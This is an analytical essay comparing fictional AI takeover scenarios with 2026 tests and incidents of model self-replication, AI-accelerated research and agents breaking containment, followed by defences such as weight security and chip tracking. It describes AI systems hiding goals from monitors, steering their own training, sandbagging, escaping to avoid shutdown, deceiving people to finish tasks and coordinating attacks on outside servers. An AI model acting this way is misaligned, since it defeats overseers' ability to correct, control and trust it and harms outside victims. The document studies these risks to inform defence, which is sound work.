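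That is a small amount of compute for a frontier system. The fictional OpenBrain has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, which is 250 times as many. But U3 still has OpenEye's chips, so it doesn't have to improve itself on these 10,000. The outside copies do work that needs a lot of contact with the world, such as trading and talking to people. The more capable copies at OpenEye do the rest and send orders through hidden channels.

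U3 then sets up biotechnology companies whose human employees think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. They are helping it make pathogens, including a mould built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, against which people and animals have no immunity. It also tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up many of their weapons. By January 2027 only 3% of people are alive. (Some of the dates conflict. The war begins in July 2026, but the pathogens appear two weeks later, in June.)

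OpenEye's best chance to act is before March 2026, while its monitoring still works. Some staff already suspect that U3's goals are drifting, but their lie detectors show nothing, and the company's nearest American competitors are only four months behind. Later, AI systems at rival companies warn that U3 is dangerous, but officials ignore the warnings because the rivals would benefit from slowing OpenEye down.

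This is an improve-first story, since U3 makes its decisive gains before any copy leaves. Afterward, the copies inside and outside work together. The order depends on U3 hiding its intentions for months while its developer makes it more capable. U3 must also win over its watchers and take control of the machines without anyone noticing a mistake. After that, leaving is easy, because U3 is in charge of preventing theft and wants the theft to succeed.

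### Sable: out of Galvanic early

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares place the escape much earlier in the order of events. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book's story with a 40-minute video version and quotes several of the story's main steps.

A company called Galvanic trains a system named Sable with a new method. Sable remembers what it learns, reasons in long strings of numbers, and performs better the more machines it runs on. It runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and produces more than a trillion of these strings. If each were equivalent to one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

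Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using several tricks that worked on earlier models. But as Sable accumulates ideas about how to think, its thoughts change so much that a trick that should have raised an alarm fails.

Sable also influences its own training. Galvanic has given it mathematics problems and will train it on its answers the next day. Training strengthens whatever thoughts seem to have led to a correct answer, so while solving some of the problems, Sable repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention.

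Sable therefore steers its own development before it escapes, though this step preserves certain ways of thinking and doesn't necessarily make it more capable. After copies escape, some break back into Galvanic, which is producing a smaller version of the model called Sable-mini. They replace Sable-mini's weights with ones that Sable has chosen. Later Sable experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but limited enough to follow orders, including one that specialises in biomedicine. The story eventually leads to a global pandemic.

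A more capable successor might have different goals from Sable's, and the narrow versions could help with this problem. If Sable needs an AI that is better at biology, it can build one without creating a rival with general capabilities.

In this story, escape can come early because Galvanic's own training, using a method whose results nobody can predict, has already made Sable capable enough to get around the safeguards. If Sable thinks better on more machines, though, an escaped copy on a few hundred chips would be less capable than the original was on 200,000. It would have to find a lot more hardware or keep some influence over the models Galvanic runs, which it does by replacing Sable-mini.

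AI in Context left some of the more speculative technology out of the video because it wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. In the video, Sable reasons in text, runs in many separate copies and fine-tunes its own weights. This kind of self-improvement would be easier to continue after an escape, because a system that holds its own weights can fine-tune them without waiting for its developer's next training run.

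### The Rogue Replication Timeline: weak systems first

Alvin Anestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on *AI 2027* in which AI systems do use their ability to survive on their own. It branches off from the original in mid-2026. Early that year, a company develops the first model that can spread without human help, and about six months later someone releases a model capable of this as open weights.

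Most of the first rogue systems don't have to break out of anything. Some people run the model without adequate safeguards, and others deliberately send copies out with cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are operating:

- 70% earn money, legally or illegally, often for the people who released them.
- 20% carry out cyberwarfare, usually with resources from a government.
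- 7% have other aims, such as helping people or spreading a message.
- 3% try to cause destruction. Governments concentrate on shutting these down, which helps to keep their share small.

Everyone knows about the rogue systems, but governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres. The systems can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and better scaffolding, and they remain far less capable than the leading companies' models. When people worry about self-improvement, experts reply that the rogue systems have too little compute to make significant progress, and that even the companies' internal models speed up research only slightly.

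The rogue systems gain the most from OpenBrain's training. In early 2027 the US government deploys Agent-2 to conduct cyberattacks autonomously, and some copies rent cloud computers. One cloud provider notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually large jobs and guesses that they are running Agent-2. Someone there copies the weights and sells access to them. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights. Within a month of the deployment, anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2, and it soon replaces most of the older rogue systems.

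By April 2027 there are about a million copies of Agent-2, so the population has doubled roughly every six or seven weeks since November. According to a reply to a reader who expected larger effects, Agent-2 is too big for the total to exceed a few million. Many countries make it a crime to pay or help rogue systems, and cloud companies have to check their customers' identities. Agent-2 gets around most of these obstacles with hacking, false identities or human accomplices.

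Up to this point, the timeline mostly describes escape without improvement. The population becomes more capable, but largely because Agent-2 takes over hardware from older systems, not because those systems improve themselves.

The timeline's first wave was due to begin in June 2026. That month, Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 12* (2026) described a worm, built by a team led by the University of Toronto, that adapted as it spread through several generations of machines on a contained network. The tracker did not count this as a public escape. A language model writes the tracker's posts, so they are weak evidence about what happened elsewhere. The worm spread and persisted, but the timeline also requires systems that can pay for themselves in the wild. The timeline's figure of 100,000 is for November 2026, so in early October it is still a forecast.

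### Agent-4 breaks out

The second escape in Anestrand's timeline is much more dangerous. In October 2027 Agent-4 discovers that OpenBrain intends to shut it down and use a safer model, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Agent-4 escapes, and OpenBrain notices. Anestrand planned for Agent-4 to develop Agent-5 outside OpenBrain while lying low so that governments would not respond by shutting down chips worldwide.

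Anestrand thought this might delay Agent-5 only slightly, because Agent-4 would have started work on it at OpenBrain. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 comes from rewriting Agent-4's network and needs less compute to run, which supports this view because Agent-4 might not need another huge training run. But 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do the research at OpenBrain, and an escaped Agent-4 would probably have far fewer, unless it could take over the hardware of other rogue systems.

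Agent-4 is already better than any human researcher when it leaves, so this part of the timeline begins as improve-first. The later gain also matters, because Agent-5 would be far more capable. Agent-4 leaves then because people have found it out and are about to replace it. If the committee had voted to continue, Agent-4 would have had little reason to risk leaving.

While planning this part, Anestrand compared four earlier escape stories. In the first two, Clippy and U3 escape unnoticed. In the third, DeepMind announces that its most advanced system has escaped, and within days the system calls the US president with demands. In the fourth, several much weaker systems leak onto the internet, and countries respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications.

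Of the four systems, only Clippy clearly becomes much more capable using computers it gains after escaping. U3 improves mostly at OpenEye, before it escapes. The third story doesn't cover improvement after the escape, and the fourth assumes shortages of data and compute that would probably keep escaped systems from improving quickly. The idea that a system could escape and then rapidly improve itself therefore depends heavily on Clippy and its invented training method.

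Early, visible escapes also give people time to prepare. In Anestrand's timeline, constant trouble from weak rogue systems creates political support for international cooperation, and fear of Agent-4 adds to it. The United States and China end up with balanced power under a treaty that superintelligent systems oversee. But Anestrand thought preparation would not help much against a superintelligence unless people had also solved alignment.

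### Escape as a last resort

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departs from the pattern because its system ranks several ways of leaving and puts self-exfiltration last. The scenario is by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and starts from a similar situation. This time OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

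Agent-4 still wants to stay at OpenBrain and align its successors to itself, but it makes other plans because the company may catch it. If it copied its own weights out, it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught. It therefore uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal it. The theft gives it access to DeepCent's chips and to a possible ally, DeepCent's own misaligned model. The two agree to cooperate, and Agent-4 helps the Chinese model become much more capable.

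In late October 2027 the US president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. DeepCent, which is also worried about sabotage, decides to freeze its copies. Agent-4 escapes only after these decisions, by sending its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world. On 5 November it publishes the weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America wants to dominate the world. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it for low-stakes tasks.

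Governments can supply far more chips than Agent-4 could easily rent in secret, but Agent-4 and its Chinese ally still put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They expect the American companies' best model, which is loyal to humans, to have a growing advantage because of those companies' compute. So they make a deal that leaves Earth to that model and gives the two of them three quarters of the rest of the universe.

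Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4's passive acceptance of its shutdown was a flaw in *AI 2027*. He thought it would probably resist, perhaps by escaping. This makes the slowdown ending less reassuring, because the vote to stop using Agent-4 could prompt it to escape. A developer would need to prevent that before announcing a shutdown, or even discussing one where the system could find out.

The AI Futures Project also says that when it published *AI 2027*, 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI but not its median forecast. It expects many of the same dynamics if such systems arrive in 2030 or 2035. The order of events in these scenarios depends more on who has the chips and how quickly systems improve than on the year superhuman AI arrives.

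The table uses the ending of *AI 2027* in which the committee votes to continue, and lists the two escapes in Anestrand's timeline separately.

| Scenario | Order | Place of improvement | Compute source | Visible event | Last point at which people could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: Agent-4 and Agent-5 | Improvement without escape | OpenBrain | OpenBrain, with permission | A leaked memo, October 2027 | Probably December 2027; the clearest chance is the October vote |
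| Clymer: U3 | Improve-first, then inside and outside copies together | Mainly OpenEye | OpenEye, plus about 10,000 H100 equivalents outside | Unexplained illnesses in 30 cities | Before U3 takes over the data centres in March 2026 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: Sable | Early escape after a large gain from ordinary training | Galvanic's training; later, narrow versions that Sable builds | Galvanic's 200,000 chips, then machines outside | A pandemic; an earlier alarm fails | Most clearly during training, before copies leave |
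| *Rogue Replication Timeline*: early rogue systems | Escape with little self-directed improvement | Outside, through fine-tuning and scaffolding; the larger gain comes from OpenBrain's Agent-2 | Rented or hacked machines, some with government backing | Rogue systems spreading openly from mid-2026 | Before the open-weight release, to prevent the wave; later action only limits it |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline*: Agent-4 | Improve-first, then further improvement outside | OpenBrain, then outside | OpenBrain, then computers it gains after leaving | OpenBrain discovers the escape, October 2027 | Before Agent-4 leaves, to prevent the escape; afterward, before it finishes Agent-5 |
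| AI Futures Project: Agent-4 | Improve-first, with self-exfiltration as a last resort | OpenBrain; it then helps DeepCent's model improve | OpenBrain, DeepCent, then willing governments | Agent-4 publishes its weights, 5 November 2027 | Before the theft in early October, to keep it contained; people can still bargain in December |

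## What tests, company figures and incidents show by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had tested whether models can copy themselves to new computers, and companies had published figures on how much their models contribute to building better ones. In a series of incidents, agents had also broken out of the environments where people were testing or training them. Almost all of this evidence concerns either escape or improvement, and no published test or incident clearly shows a system doing both, in either order.

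### Models that copy themselves in tests

AISI published RepliBench in 2025 to measure how close models were to replicating on their own. Like Barrett and Baum, AISI started from a fault tree. It broke the four abilities that replication requires into smaller parts, which led to 20 evaluations with a total of 65 tasks. In one, an agent has to pass simulated email and text-message checks to sign up for a cloud account. In another, it sets up copies of itself across a network, and each copy then has to do the same.

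The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. But a model got credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would get credit about half the time, and a system trying to steal its own weights might not get ten attempts.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of these evaluations, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. In a real escape, a model would have to complete all these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages and could not retry, it would complete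 all four about 13% of the time.

AISI uses the results mainly as evidence of inability. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice. A low score may also partly reflect avoidance rather than inability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue once they noticed they were in a simulation.

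A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The team told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to another device, without saying how, and gave each one ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests. Eleven systems could do this. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion.

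The Fudan team mainly chose models whose weights are public. An agent that relies on GPT or Gemini over the internet can copy its scaffolding, but the copy stops working if the company switches off its servers. The team presented its results as a correction to reports by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their own models could do only a few of the subtasks of replication. The findings conflict less than this suggests, because the Fudan systems already had access to the device they were copying themselves to and did not have to break into anything or steal their weights from a guarded server.

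In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested agents without that access. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffolding onto it, and run the copy. The table gives results for some of the agents. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

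| Agent | Weights it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model's | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model's | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model's | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model's | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
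| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals, which is reasonable for measuring ability. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 drops to 15% and the larger Qwen model to 7%.

Palisade could use the strongest agents, Claude and GPT, only through their companies' servers, so it had them copy a Qwen model instead of themselves. The experiment shows that a frontier model can install a fairly large model on a server it has broken into, and that a much weaker model can do the same with its own weights. It did not test whether a frontier model can copy itself, which would also require getting its weights out of the developer's data centre.

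The copies could go on to make more copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each in turn. It ran without human help for 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which they ended the experiment. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though each server had a different flaw. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one more copy. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the population would grow only if the average copy produced more than one new copy before somebody removed it.

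Without anyone suggesting it, some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models, instead of transferring the file from the first machine. Open weights offer the same shortcut in Segerie's scenario.

### Easy targets, and agents that had orders

Each server in the Palisade experiment had one easy flaw and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even medium monitoring could make the results much less alarming. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. A frontier model might be far larger than 100 gigabytes, and Agent-3 in *AI 2027* is a hundred times that size.

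The tests also stop early. Palisade counted a success when the new copy answered a request, so no copy had to earn money, pay for its machine or hide from someone looking for it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who argue that the ability to make a copy matters much less than a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools. Palisade's copies also had the same weights as the original model and didn't have to become more capable, so the experiment is evidence about escape without improvement.

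The agents in these tests also had instructions to replicate or to carry out a step of replication. Evidence that a model might try to escape without being told to comes mostly from artificial scenarios. AISI describes research at Anthropic in which models faced training that conflicted with their values and tried to copy out their weights to preserve those values. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. In some of the Fudan trials, systems working on an unrelated task detected a planned shutdown and copied themselves before it happened.

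These cases fit the idea that the threat of retraining could prompt a system to escape early. But they are weak evidence about how often that would happen, because researchers built each scenario to make an escape attempt possible and attractive.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, later reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

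### The companies' own figures on AI research

Evidence on improvement comes from inside the companies, and until November 2026 most of it came from their own publications. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the result would be skewed if they overrate or underrate Claude's part.

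The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This claim too rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

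Neither announcement shows how much of this counts as self-directed improvement. A system that leads a quarter of the work must be making many choices, but the share doesn't show whether it decides what to train the next model on or which results to trust. A model that leads 26% of the work could have far less influence over its successor's goals than one that leads 5%.

The figures also don't show how much faster progress has become. Anthropic addressed that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September, and found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card did estimate a speedup of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

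Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress because its safety policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold when its overall capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development to guard against misconduct.

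### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

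The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

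The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where performance may improve faster than on messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

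Cotra, who wrote the story of Alex in 2022 and now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it hadn't, and in its early November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

These positions are closer than they sound. An estimate of at least 1.5 is compatible with METR's interval, and the dispute is partly about whether the true figure is above or below 2. The result also depends on how much of the increase is credited to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That is a large effect, but it falls short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace.

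Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If everyone's useful research output had really grown twelvefold, one might expect the models to be improving much more than twice as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated, or the gains may have come on tasks that weren't limiting the research. The comparison is rough because not everyone used that model and its effects may not yet have reached the scores. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this as well.

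In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 roughly doubles the overall pace of progress in March 2027, so Anthropic reached a similar speed about five months ahead of the fictional company. In both cases, people still direct the research. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using models as assistants, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On this evidence, most of the gain in 2026 came from people training models in the ordinary way with much faster help. The share directed by the models themselves was growing, but nobody outside Anthropic could say how large it was.

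Outsiders would have had trouble seeing even the speedup, a situation Chan and colleagues had warned about. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the trend. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

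### Small rogue deployments, but fragile ones

A system that improves inside a company might also try to run copies of itself there in secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start such a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored the models.

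METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but could not make it very robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The reasons are specific to the models of that time. Agents could complete projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in reimplementing a program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions. The most capable models also needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitoring systems could read that reasoning.

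Agents given difficult tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that exceeded its authority just to finish a task could still start a rogue deployment, for example by taking extra compute to meet a deadline and leaving something running.

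80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a test in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. An AI that has to think in readable text would be at a disadvantage the researcher didn't have, because monitors could read its reasoning.

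METR disclosed several limits of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers would not have known if one had left because of unwelcome findings. Companies could also redact or anonymise information they had supplied, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depended on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

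METR's report also excludes "indirect undermining of human control". This bears directly on the order of events, because the phrase seems to cover Agent-4's main route to power in *AI 2027*, shaping its successor through assigned work. A company could be safe from rogue deployments and still be vulnerable to an AI shaping its successor this way.

The findings also describe models that are now more than half a year old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its November assessment of Anthropic concerned the pace of research instead. METR's other outside checks vary in depth. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication,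 though it made no redactions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran with about 1,200 agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they turned an internal software registry into a message board and looked together for ways around their restrictions. METR investigated in August and counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July and ran code on 41 of its working machines.

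The agents seem to have been motivated by the test itself, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how it scored them. OpenAI described the behaviour as misaligned. Neither finding describes an attempt at self-improvement, and a higher score would not have made the agents more capable. Accounts of the attack describe agents operating from OpenAI's systems and do not mention stolen weights. The agents did not need to take their weights, since they could send commands to Hugging Face's machines while the models kept running at OpenAI.

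This was a containment failure rather than an escape as defined here, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI later conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led to an earlier response.

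The incident was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense either, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, though it did not know about their message board or their attack. This is consistent with METR's earlier finding. METR had doubted that agents could hide a large operation from a company that was actively investigating them, and for most of July OpenAI does not appear to have been investigating. The attack shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without permission on a developer's own systems. Agent-4 and Clymer's U3 both depend on that ability, although they plan much further ahead.

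### Open doors and late disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the test environments should have been sealed off, but a mistake let the models reach the open internet. Mythos 5 had published a software package containing malicious code, which ran on 15 systems.

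In these breaches, the agents' commands and some of their code left containment. The disclosure did not describe any model copying its weights or improving itself. The package could keep running after Anthropic ended the test, but it was ordinary malware that Mythos 5 had written, not a copy of the model. The faulty evaluations dated back to April, so some of the activity may have gone unreported for about three months. METR has since begun its own investigation.

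More cases became public in the autumn, though most had happened months earlier. The table draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Tom's Guide, and Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026).

| What happened | When | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some posed as its administrator | By late May | Early September |
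| Agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada and failed; the research lab Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | 9 October |
| During an AISI test, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware | Summer | By 9 September; Anthropic's review followed on 23 October |
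| A Meta model broke into another company's systems after a testing firm accidentally gave it internet access | Not stated | August |

A company can detect an incident long before disclosing it. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before saying so. But outsiders sometimes found the activity first or added to what the company had found. On 25 September, OpenAI reported that its agents had visited US government websites in unexpected ways, but said it had found no evidence of a compromise. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* recounts that Transluce, on the same day, described a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

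Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and hides the practical causes. Critics in the industry similarly blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. Poor security explains the cases at Anthropic and Meta fairly well, since someone had left a connection open, but it explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because those agents worked around restrictions that did exist. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test is an intermediate case. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from its attack, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

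In 2026, agents far less capable than Bostrom's confined AI escaped from poorly secured environments, which makes it more plausible that an AI would escape before improving itself. Taking a frontier model's weights would still be much harder than sending commands, and no agent in these accounts did so.

### An agent that got online during training

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, while it was training a model. An agent got past a filter that should have kept it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI ended the affected run and later paused other training of its most capable models. Sending questions to a chatbot doesn't move any weights, and the published accounts don't mention a copied model or any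 gain in capability.

Even so, this incident comes closest to connecting escape with improvement, because it happened during training, when an agent's actions can change later versions of the model. A breakout during an ordinary test leaves the model unchanged. If the chatbot's answers had helped the agent and training had rewarded the result, later versions would have become more likely to seek outside help. The breakout would then have changed the model while it was still running on OpenAI's chips.

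Sable also influences its own training, but deliberately. An agent that has learned to find answers could contact a chatbot just because that is a quick way to get an answer. Nor would this necessarily improve the agent, since a model that learns to look up answers can score higher without getting better at working them out.

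## Where interventions take effect under each order

A better filter would have kept OpenAI's agent offline in September 2026. It would have made no difference to a system that stayed on OpenAI's chips, because that system would never have had to get past it. Most defences against a takeover likewise act at only one step, on computers that belong to one kind of owner, so their value depends on what the system does first.

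### Keeping the weights in

Weight security means the locks, permissions and network limits that keep anyone, including the model itself, from copying the weights out of a data centre. It matters most just before an early escape, when the system has only the skills it got from ordinary training and faces defences that people built and still understand. If those defences hold, the escape-first scenario ends there. Limits on outgoing data also work without anyone having to guess what the system intends, because they slow down any very large file, whoever sends it.

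These limits do little to stop small messages, such as the commands that OpenAI's agents sent to Hugging Face. A developer also cannot guard a file that other people already have, as in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*.

In the improve-first order, the same defences face a stronger opponent, which may also help to run them. Clymer's U3 escapes by leaving OpenEye's security holes open. Companies have started to give their models security work. Anthropic used its own AI systems to find more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal networks, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company is replacing outside software with its own where it can, and that Claude has sped up this work. Both steps probably make theft by people harder. Neither report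 gives any sign that Claude has deliberately left a hole open, but a developer that wants its security to hold against its own model has to check the model's security work without relying on that model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) ties the timing of security to the improvement step. It recommends that companies reach at least the fourth of five levels on a widely used security scale by the time an internal system could replace a top AI researcher. Rapid self-improvement might begin at about that point, so a company that waited for signs of an escape attempt could be too late. The paper also recommends that no employee be able to run a large fine-tuning job without monitoring, which would hinder a system that tried to improve itself in secret. But security around the weights would not block a system that never leaves and whose improvement the company itself orders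 and pays for.

### Customers, chips and growth outside

Identity checks at cloud companies and tracking of advanced chips take effect after a system has escaped, and they matter most if it still has to improve. A cloud company could easily overlook the 160 rented chips that might keep a system going, but a system that wanted 10,000 would have to pass many small checks or place one conspicuous order. Such checks could keep an escaped system small, though they probably couldn't eliminate it.

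A system that improved before it escaped depends less on outside chips, especially if it can still use its developer's chips, as U3 can. No check will work on a host that wants the system there, such as the governments that accept Agent-4's help in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Current proposals for tracking chips are mostly meant to keep advanced hardware out of China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi lists three American bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. That would also help investigators find a cluster, but they would still need the owner's records to learn what it was running and for whom.

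Chip tracking also misses a company that improves its models on hardware it already has. Stix and colleagues point out that better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Outsiders could then no longer treat big hardware purchases as a sign of big advances, as they have until now.

### Tests before release

AI companies usually run their most thorough safety tests before they release a model to the public. That timing makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but it is too late if the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model, because staff may have relied on it for months by then. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems entirely for internal use, and those systems would never undergo tests that depend on a public release.

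Release tests are decisive in escapes where people let the system out themselves. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so testing whether the model can spread and support itself is useful only before publication.

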